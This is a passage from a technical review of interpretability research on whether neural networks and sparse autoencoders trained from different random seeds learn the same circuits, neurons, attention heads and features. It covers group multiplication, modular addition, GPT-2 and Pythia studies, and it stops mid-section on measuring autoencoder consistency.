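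Their tasks involved groups. A group is a set of operations that can each be undone, where doing any two in succession has the same effect as an operation in the set. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form the group $S_5$, and addition modulo 113 forms another. The network receives two operations, $a$ and $b$, and has to output their combination.

The proposed algorithm uses what mathematicians call a representation, which assigns each operation $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$ so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations. The network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

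$$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

where tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. The score is highest when the three matrices cancel out, which happens for the correct answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score becomes $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, the same as before apart from a factor of two.

$S_5$ has six basic representations that a network can use. The sign representation assigns +1 to shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, so a network that uses it alone can rule out only half of the answers. The standard representation assigns a different 4-by-4 matrix to each shuffle, so it is enough on its own to determine the answer.

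Chughtai and colleagues first analysed one network trained on $S_5$. Of its 128 hidden units, seven handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard one, and two never fired. Removing the standard part of the hidden activity made the network worse than guessing, but removing the sign part left the error very small. They then trained networks of two architectures on seven groups with four seeds each, and another 50 networks on $S_5$ alone.

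The algorithm appeared for every group and in both architectures, which supports weak universality. The networks' representations, their number and the order in which they appeared varied from seed to seed, which counts against strong universality. The 50 networks did, however, learn the sign and standard representations most often and three others less often, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Networks most often had two representations, though some had more.

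The team had expected networks to learn simpler representations more often, but simplicity explained only part of the pattern. A variant of the standard representation has matrices of the same size and performs better for the same total size of weights, yet networks learned it less often.

They had found only two of the six possible circuits in their first network. A single run had been enough to work out the algorithm, but they needed many runs to find out which circuits occur and how often. They suggested that the "periodic table" of features that Olah and colleagues had imagined might still exist, as a list of possible components from which each network learns a few.

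### Matrices or card positions

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiments on $S_5$ (the shuffles of five cards) and on shuffles of six cards, and described a different algorithm. They noticed that the input almost every hidden unit received from a shuffle took only a few distinct values. All shuffles in the same coset gave the unit the same value. A coset here is a set of shuffles that share some property, such as moving the card in place 5 to place 1.

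Suppose a unit helps test whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place $m$, and the second moves the card in some place $n$ to place 1, so the card from place 5 reaches place 1 exactly when $m$ and $n$ are the same. The weights assign the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places, and the unit receives the number for $n$ minus the number for $m$. If the result is positive, the unit fires, which shows that the card has not reached place 1. If the result is zero or negative, the unit stays silent, so a second unit with the opposite signs detects the negative cases. When both units are silent, the card has reached place 1.

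There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and their combined results identify any of the 120 shuffles. Other units use other kinds of coset. Every network the team trained also had at least two units that distinguish even from odd shuffles.

One reason two research teams could study the same kind of network and disagree is that the two algorithms can produce the same outputs. For the standard representation, an answer's score is the number of cards it moves to the correct place, minus one. In the card-position account, an answer's score also depends on how many of its five cards pass their tests. Both algorithms therefore rank the answers identically, and analysing the outputs can't distinguish them.

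The two accounts differ in how the hidden units combine the two shuffles, which was the least complete part of the earlier analysis. Chughtai and colleagues found that the product of the matrices accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the units for the standard representation. Most of the rest reflected one shuffle or the other separately. Stander and colleagues observed only a few distinct values, which is good evidence for their account of this step, and they also tested the proposed circuit with causal experiments. Their result shows that a formula can predict a network's outputs very well and still misdescribe its units. It doesn't overturn the finding that different seeds lead to different representations.

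### Clocks and pizzas

A similar disagreement arose over modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the trigonometric method the Clock, because it adds angles the way we add hours on a clock face. Its second step requires multiplying a value from $a$ by a value from $b$, which attention heads can do. The team removed this ability from some networks by fixing the attention at a constant value, and found that these networks used another method.

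In the Pizza method, the network takes the midpoint between the positions of $a$ and $b$ on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right line, and absolute values are enough for that. Ordinary units can easily compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. The drawback is that the midpoint of two numbers on opposite sides of the circle lies at or near the centre, where all the lines meet. The score reflects this:

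$$\text{Pizza score}(c) = \left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 modulo 7. With $k=1$, the Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for all three sums, while the Pizza gives it scores of 1, 0.62 and 0.22, respectively.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the method in a network trained modulo 59. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between $a$ and $b$ with constant attention, but not with ordinary attention. They also slightly changed the stored positions of $a$ and $b$, one at a time, and compared the effects. The two effects should be the same if only the midpoint matters, and their similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of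 the variation in its outputs, and the Clock formula about 75%.

The two example networks differed in architecture as well as method, so they are not two individuals of one kind. The team then trained many networks with different mixes of constant and ordinary attention. Low proportions of ordinary attention mostly produced Pizzas and high proportions produced Clocks. The boundary was fairly sharp and moved as the networks became wider. Some networks near it may use one method for some circles and the other for the rest. Whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza method therefore depends in large part on its architecture, while the frequencies it uses depend on the seed.

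These two methods don't account for every network. By the team's strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy stored the numbers in circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team did not explain most of those.

### Neighbours on the circle

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only 10 is in both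 sets.

This can't work directly for a prime such as 113, which has no smaller factors to divide by. The team's proposal replaces exact sets of remainders with approximate ones, each made up of neighbouring numbers on the circle for some frequency. In the example modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2. On the circle for frequency 3, the numbers come in the order 1, 6, 4, 2, 0, 5, 3, so 1 is between 3 and 6, and those three have the positive scores. Only 1, the correct answer, is in both sets.

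On this account, a network learns a few frequencies more or less at random and forms units that respond to different groups of neighbours on each circle. It then adds the units' contributions to identify the answer. After a relabelling that turns every frequency into frequency 1, units from Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention looked much the same.

The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If $n$ is the modulus, $m$ randomly chosen frequencies are enough when

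$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

"Enough" means that, with probability at least $\rho$, the score of the correct answer exceeds every other score by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own value. For $n = 113$, an even chance of a 10% lead requires four frequencies. The five runs of Nanda and colleagues had three to five. McCracken and colleagues found that the number rises roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in all three kinds of network. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable table of positions are an exception to the prediction, because they learn all the available frequencies.

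For permutations, the evidence for a common algorithm comes from earlier work by Stander and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues present universality across other groups as a conjecture to test.

### At what level two runs are alike

McCracken and colleagues accept that Clocks and Pizzas use very different circuits. They liken the two to programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. They disagree with Zhong and colleagues largely about which differences matter enough to call two algorithms different. One way to decide is to ask what each description predicts will happen when someone changes the neural network.

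| Description | Where it applies | What it predicts about an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Adds modulo 113 | Every successful run | Nothing about any particular component |
| Combines a few frequencies | Clocks and Pizzas | Removing all of a run's own frequencies ruins it |
| Uses the Pizza method | Networks with little or no ordinary attention | With one circle left, errors depend on $a - b$ |
| Uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | One run | Which frequencies to remove |

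The first description applies equally to all successful runs, but only because it restates the task. The second is more useful, although removing frequency 14, which mattered in the main network, would not harm any of the other four runs.

The third description matters even though Clocks and Pizzas can both answer every question correctly. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$. The accuracy of a Clock treated the same way did not depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$. Like the hidden synaptic differences in *Tritonia*, the difference between Clocks and Pizzas has little effect until something damages the network. Similarly, the crab circuits with different conductances produce similar rhythms but can respond differently to the same change.

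The right level depends on the purpose. The account based on neighbours is specific enough to forecast how many frequencies a new run will use. A researcher who wants to disable addition in that run needs its actual frequencies, but the general account makes them easy to find because it reduces the search to a Fourier analysis of the output weights over 56 candidates. Weak universality is valuable here because researchers can derive a complete list of candidates mathematically, whereas they have no such list for networks trained on photographs or text.

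## Language models trained from different random seeds

The language models in these studies are transformers. They read a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give every possible next token a probability. Researchers have no list of the methods a model might use to make these predictions, so they train the same model several times and see what recurs.

### Units in five runs of GPT-2

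Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for units that recur across training runs of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They used an open replication with five training runs at each of two sizes. They ran 100 million tokens of text through each trained model and recorded the activation of every hidden unit. Then, for each unit in one model, they searched the other four of the same size for the units whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

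The medium-sized model has 98,304 of these units, so some good matches will arise by chance. Two runs may also hold the same information in differently mixed units, as in the example with curves and fur, where the best correlation was 0.71. To allow for both effects, the team multiplied the activations in each layer of the other runs by a random table of numbers, which replaced the units with random mixtures of units. A unit's score is how much better it matches real units than mixtures:

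$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ and unit $j$ of run $m$, $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ and mixture $j$, and the sum covers the four other runs. A unit would score 0.60 if its correlations averaged 0.85 with its best partners and 0.25 with its best mixtures. The team called a unit universal if it scored above 0.5.

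Only 1,253 units in the medium-sized model passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 1.26% in Pythia-160M (160 million), a public model from the research group EleutherAI. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer recurring units, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the small GPT-2 and Pythia-160M are close in size.

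They also acknowledge that the cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary. But recurrence doesn't seem to be just a chance match between two runs. A unit with a close partner in one run usually had close partners in the other three, and most partners were at a similar depth in the network.

Many of these recurring units still don't meet Bullock's requirement that an identified neuron be distinct from every other neuron in the same animal, because they have near duplicates in their own run. The team counted 105 units that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Their search also allowed several units in one run to be matched to the same unit in another. A group of near duplicates that recurs from run to run is more like a fly's cell type than an identified neuron such as R15.

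### What the recurring units do

Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of the recurring units into families by testing what makes them fire.

| Family | What makes a unit fire |
|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word |
| Alphabet | One letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma |
| Position | How far into the text the token is |
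| Syntax | A grammatical property, such as negation or a plural |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical writing or places in Canada |

Unigram units are the most common family and lie mainly in the first two layers. Alphabet units passed the cutoff for only 18 of the 26 letters.

The team also classified units by their effect on the model's output. Some raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, while others lower it. In all five runs of the medium-sized model, units that raise probabilities became more common after the midpoint of the network, and units that lower them predominated at the very end. Because this regularity is in the proportions of units, like the statistics of the mushroom body's wiring, a researcher can rely on it in a new run without finding any particular unit's counterpart.

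Experiments on single units required only one training run. One unit in the last layer of the medium-sized model has large weights but hardly favours any token over another. When the team increased its activation, the model ranked the correct next token much the same, but spread probability more evenly across tokens. The unit therefore appears to affect how confident the model's predictions are.

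Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five runs of the small GPT-2 at three points in training to see when recurring units appear. The share of recurring units was 4.74% after 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through, and rose to 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of the units that recurred at one point still recurred at the next. The team scored each pair of runs separately, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable with those given earlier in this section. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 raised the final share to 11.33%, and raising it to 0.6 reduced the share to 2.41%, so most units had no counterpart at either cutoff.

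The same team found that setting the outputs of recurring units to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer. They report that zeroing all the other units changed the predictions very little. That is hard to accept as worded, because it would mean a model could lose about 95% of its hidden units with little effect. Recurring units have unusually large weights, so each might well matter more than an average unit, but this doesn't make the rest dispensable.

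### Comparing attention heads

At each token, an attention head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It then collects information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. For a given text, a head's weights form a table with one row and one column per token. Tables from different training runs are easy to compare because the tokens are in the same order for every model.

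Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 configurations of small language models to measure the stability of their attention heads. The configurations differed in the number of layers and heads, the training method, and whether the model had hidden units as well as heads. They trained 24 of the configurations 50 times each and two versions of the small GPT-2 five times each, for a total of 1,210 runs.

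1. Give the same 100 short texts to two runs and record every head's table.

2. Compare the head's table with that of each head in the same layer of the other run, and average over the texts. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tables have the same proportions.

3. Keep the score of the best match.

4. Repeat this with all the other runs and average the best scores.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. Other deep models had a similar dip, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. When the team allowed matches from any layer, the best match for most heads was still in the same layer, although for heads in the middle layers it was more likely to be in a neighbouring one.

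Heads in the middle layers also differ most from the other heads in their own layer. This complicates the comparison, because the score does not correct for chance matches. If all eight heads in a layer have almost the same table, each will closely match a head in another run even though none has a particular counterpart there. High stability in the early and late layers may partly reflect this redundancy.

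The score also has a minimum above zero. The first token of a text has only itself to attend to, so the first row is the same for every head. Suppose a text has two tokens. At the second token, one head gives all its weight to the first token, and another gives all its weight to the second. The heads do opposite things in the only row where they can differ, but the cosine similarity of their tables is

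$$\frac{1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

For a text of $T$ tokens, the minimum is $1/T$. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the texts from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of that fall could come from the minimum dropping from 0.2 to 0.02. The lower minimum can't explain the dip in the middle layers, because every layer received the same texts.

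### Importance, weight decay and the residual stream

To test whether unstable heads are just ones the model hardly uses, Bali and colleagues switched off each head in one run in turn and measured how much worse the predictions became. Unstable heads tended to be more important relative to their neighbours in deeper layers than in early ones. If this is right, the heads that most need explaining are among the least likely to have counterparts in another run. But the team describes the correlations within layers as small and somewhat noisy, so the result is tentative.

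Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, had a clearer effect. It made heads more stable from one run to another in models with eight or twelve layers and in all the models without hidden units, and it hardly changed the quality of their predictions. The team suspects that instability comes partly from weights growing too large. Layers in which the heads had larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, did tend to be less stable, but the strength of this correlation in the deeper models varied widely, from −0.03 to −0.84.

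The heads and hidden units all add their outputs to the residual stream, a list of activations for each token that passes from layer to layer. Bali and colleagues found that this stream was consistently more similar across runs than the heads were, which they suggest may be why runs with different heads behave alike. However, their measure of stream similarity ignores rotation, so the two runs in the curves-and-fur example would score perfectly. The head score does not ignore rotation, and the two scores are not on the same scale.

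### The induction circuit

A circuit can recur across training runs even if its attention heads have different numbers in each run. One well-known circuit continues phrases that appeared earlier in the text. If "Vera Lindqvist" appears in a text and "Vera" appears again later, and each name is one token, the circuit helps the model predict "Lindqvist" next.

1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "Lindqvist", it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Vera".

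2. An induction head in a later layer acts at the second "Vera". It attends to the place where the stream records a preceding "Vera", which is "Lindqvist", and raises the probability that "Lindqvist" comes next.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in 2022. They found that the heads emerge at about the time models become much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to improve later predictions.

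Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied a 3-million-parameter model with two layers of eight attention heads, numbered from 0. In their main run, heads 1 and 4 of the first layer are previous-token heads, and heads 6 and 7 of the second are induction heads. In earlier work, Baker and colleagues measured how small changes to each head's weights affected the prediction of different kinds of tokens, including those in repeated phrases. These measurements distinguished the heads of this circuit in four runs that differed in their starting weights and data order.

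Wang and colleagues used these measurements to make a map for each run. Two pieces of text lie close together on a map if the heads affect their prediction in similar ways. Repeated phrases, numbers, brackets and other kinds of text tended to fall in the same regions in all four runs. This is stronger evidence than finding one head in each run that copies repeated phrases, because it covers how all the heads together handle many kinds of text.

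The numbers 6 and 7 apply only to that run, because the heads in one layer are as interchangeable as the units of network P. The order of the layers does matter, because the induction head needs information from the previous-token head. In a two-layer model, the previous-token head must therefore be in the first layer and the induction head in the second. A researcher can find the induction heads in a new run by giving the model a random series of tokens twice and checking which heads attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token.

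### Heads that settle the meaning of a word

Pythia is useful for studying how models change during training because EleutherAI published copies of the models from many stages, along with extra runs from other seeds for the smaller sizes. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used these copies to study ambiguous words such as "lamb", which people read differently in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how far apart a model's activations for "lamb" were in the two contexts and compared this distance with people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

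In Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, agreement with the ratings changed abruptly around steps 1,000 and 2,000. It was close to its final level by step 2,000, about 1.4% of the way through training. Over roughly the same period, two heads in layer 3 increasingly attended from the noun to the adjective. Rivière and Trott report that they reproduced this analysis across all the seeds of Pythia-14M. In the much larger Pythia-410M, the candidate heads were spread over many layers, mostly early ones but a few near the end.

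They also tested whether these heads responded to the clue about meaning. An adjective usually comes just before its noun, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would pass the original test. When they put words such as "kind of" between the two, or moved the clue to a verb, the heads in the 14M model were sensitive to the change, whereas several in the 410M model still attended to the clue. Removing the candidate heads did impair performance, particularly in the smaller model. Two heads in different runs can therefore pass the same test for different reasons, and a match based on one kind of sentence may fail on another.

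### Rotating one run onto another

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, makes a much stronger claim about recurrence. It claims that separate runs compute the same function with the same features, but that the activations in their residual streams differ by a rotation.

The idea is plausible because the residual stream can be transformed in more ways than a layer of hidden units without changing what the model computes. A fixed function acts on each hidden unit separately, so mixing the units generally changes what the layer computes. The heads and hidden units read from the residual stream and write to it through separate tables of weights. Apart from complications in how models rescale the stream, one could rotate its activations and adjust all the tables to match, and the model would still produce the same outputs.

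McCann tested the claim on a toy transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets, and on nine runs of Pythia-70m. For each kind of model, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one run and used it to reconstruct the activations of another. The score was the share of variance explained, so always guessing the average would score 0. On Pythia, the average score ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 depending on the layer.

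McCann then fitted a rotation from one batch of activations:

$$R = \arg\min_{O}\ \left\lVert A_2\,O - A_1 \right\rVert$$

Here $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two runs' activations for the same tokens, and $O$ can be any rotation or reflection. After this correction, the scores on Pythia rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

This shows that a direct comparison of coordinates can greatly understate what two runs have in common, but not that their features match. In the toy model, McCann also gave the autoencoder random noise with the same averages and covariances as the real activations. The noise scored between 0.94 and 0.98, and the rotated activations scored hardly better, between 0.976 and 0.990. Lining up the directions in which activations vary most is therefore almost enough for a good score, even if nothing else matches.

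More specific tests gave weaker agreement. On Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation between the activations of the same latent in two runs from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, still far below the correlation of 1 that identical features would give. In the toy model, McCann aligned the runs' weights as well as possible, then used the effects of removing components from one run to predict the effects in another. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, although the runs' outputs were nearly the same.

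McCann also found that the fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. This is unsurprising, because nothing ties the coordinates of one run to those of another. The result isn't evidence of shared features, since the best rotation between two unrelated sets of activations could also look random.

Another of the preprint's results is difficult to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained separate autoencoders on the different Pythia runs and compared the directions of their latents without rotating them. In the middle layers, the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. Pythia-70m's stream has 512 dimensions, so the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.04, and even the best of several thousand random candidates would reach less than 0.2. But autoencoders that started from the same random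 weights could produce such matches whatever the language models had learned.

### Whether the outputs converge

If two runs make different predictions, some of the differences between their parts may be differences in what they compute, and not only in how they compute it. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of five runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

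$$D(p,q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

where $s$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is 0 when the two lists are identical and grows as they diverge. The team averaged it over 4,662 tokens of text at many stages of training.

| Training steps | Agreement between runs | What the models' predictions are like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Every token is about equally likely |
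| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | They follow how common each token is overall |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | They begin to depend on the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly in the larger models | In-context learning improves |

Agreement between runs fell even as every run improved. For example, suppose that "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely after a certain phrase. Early in training, two runs both give "tea" a probability of 0.95 because it is the more common word overall. They agree perfectly, but each has a divergence of 0.83 from the true distribution. Later, one gives "tea" 0.7 and the other gives it 0.3. Each run's divergence from the true distribution has fallen to 0.09, while the divergence between the runs has risen to 0.34. Close agreement between runs therefore does not show that they have learned much.

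By the end of training, runs of the larger models agreed more closely again, while runs of the smallest disagreed about as much as they had at the start. Agreement also depended on the word. Runs came to agree on frequent words and function words such as "the", but on rare words they finished further apart than they had started.

The final phase starts around step 2,000, as in-context learning rises. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help stabilise training. Rivière and Trott saw their changes at about the same time. The shared timing doesn't establish a cause, because many things change early in training. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the gradual increase in the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step, could have influenced these early phases.

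### Repeated runs of large models

The largest models these teams compared across seeds have only a few hundred million parameters. Gurnee and colleagues explain that training a large model several times costs too much. A developer that has paid for one training run has little commercial reason to pay for four more just to compare the models' units.

Some comparisons don't require repeated training runs. Gurnee and colleagues looked at where units that raise and lower token probabilities are located in five Pythia models of different sizes, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and found much the same pattern as in GPT-2. That extends the finding about proportions to larger models, but they examined only one model of each size, so the comparison can't show how many units would recur if EleutherAI trained the largest one again.

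Extrapolating from the small models is also risky because their predictions and their heads show different trends. Larger Pythia models agreed more closely in their predictions, whereas deeper models in the study by Bali and colleagues had less stable heads in their middle layers. Two runs of a very large model might therefore make almost the same predictions but have heads that are harder to match than those of GPT-2.

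## Sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same model

Few hidden units in GPT-2 had close counterparts in other training runs, and many units in neural networks respond to several unrelated things. Superposition could cause both problems, so researchers began looking for features as directions in a model's activations instead of as single units. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which some hope will eventually list every feature in a language model. Such a list might let people check, for example, that the model never lies.

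That hope depends on a model having one correct list of features. A simple test is to train an SAE twice on the same model, from different random seeds, and compare the two lists.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The items in an SAE's dictionary are called latents. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 numbers for each token, and an SAE might have 16,384 latents but use only 64 of them at a time.

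1. The encoder decides which latents are active. Each latent has its own 768 weights. The encoder multiplies the model's activations by these weights, adds up the products and a bias, and applies a function that returns zero for most latents and never returns a negative number.

2. The decoder rebuilds the activations. Each latent also has a direction, which is another list of 768 numbers. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results, along with a constant.

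3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the rebuilt activations close to the originals while keeping the number of active latents small.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write these steps as

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i z_i$$

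Here $h$ is the list of original activations, $z$ is the list of latent activations, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version of $h$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that training reduces. The last term, the L1 penalty, discourages the SAE from using many latents at once. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty, because it keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero.

The earlier comparisons between training runs involved several language models, so a difference between runs could be a difference between individual models. Here researchers keep the same language model and retrain only the sparse autoencoder (SAE) they use to study it. The closest biological comparison is two people tracing neurons in the same photographs of one worm. If two SAEs disagree, the disagreement may come from the method, like the technical noise in the fly connectomes.

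### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the output of one hidden layer of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents. They trained both on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

They paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this test, 42% were shared. The similarities formed two groups, one high and one low, so the division isn't just a product of the cutoff. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

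Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, the share missing from all eight would be $0.58^8$, or about 1%. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, and some are probably very unlikely to.

Latents that don't recur can still be easy to interpret. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately where the latent would fire. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher with only the second SAE would probably not have found the country-name latent.

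The overlap between runs rose with longer training. It fell when Paulo and Belrose gave the SAEs more latents or let more of them be active at once. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more between runs than TopK SAEs did.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

With only two SAEs, a researcher can't tell a latent that usually recurs from one that recurred by luck. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. For each latent in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The latent's reappearance rate is that count divided by 95.

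The average rate was about 0.75, which isn't comparable to the 42% figure. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree. The GPT-2 SAEs also had half as many latents and were trained on a different model and a different kind of activation.

Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The team called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Roughly half the latents were stable and 8–10% were unstable. Training the SAEs for longer reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

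Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling. Their automatic descriptions mentioned patterns such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable latents more often responded to phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents.

To see how much each kind of latent contributes, the team set some of them to zero and passed the reconstructed activations back into GPT-2. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction and worsened GPT-2's predictions only modestly, while removing a quarter as many stable ones did much more damage.

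These results suggest that a typical unstable latent matters little to the model's ordinary performance. However, they are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that matters only in rare situations would barely affect them. This could be a problem for anyone looking for rare but dangerous behavior.

### The same space, divided differently

A latent can fail to reappear because the new SAE does not capture something, or because that SAE represents the same part of the activations with a different set of directions.

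Suppose the activations have only three numbers. One SAE, A, uses the three coordinate axes as its directions, and another, B, uses

$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad b_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

B's three directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so they span the whole three-dimensional space, as A's do. The cosine similarity between an axis and one of B's directions is either 2/3 or −1/3, so with a cutoff of 0.7 the two SAEs have no directions in common.

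The training objective may not favor either solution. A reconstructs the activations (4, 4, 1) with latent activations of 4, 4 and 1, while B uses 5, 2 and 2. Both reconstructions are perfect and use three latents, and both sets of latent activations sum to 9, so the L1 penalty is the same too. The random starting weights could then determine which solution training finds.

Sparser data can distinguish A from B. A can represent the activations (3, 0, 0) with a single latent at 3. B would need latents at 2, 2 and −1, which is impossible because latent activations can't be negative. Directions are therefore most likely to be ambiguous where several features are active together within a small shared space.

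Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The directions of unstable latents spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable latents. The main dimensions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs.

The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of an average direction's squared length. In a more convincing test, the team trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run. It did almost as well on other runs, with a score of around 0.7 out of 1. Unstable latents therefore tend to lie in the same region of the space across runs, even when no individual latent has a counterpart.

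The team also made artificial data with known true features. In a 32-dimensional space, 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to cause instability. The team acknowledges that this result doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

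### Making SAEs agree

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations rather than a universal list of the features the model uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think it is too early to give up on consistency between runs. They argue that researchers should aim for it and report it routinely, because without it they have to interpret the latents again every time someone trains a new SAE.

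They measure consistency as the average similarity of matched latents,

$$\text{consistency}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\left(a_i,\ a'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

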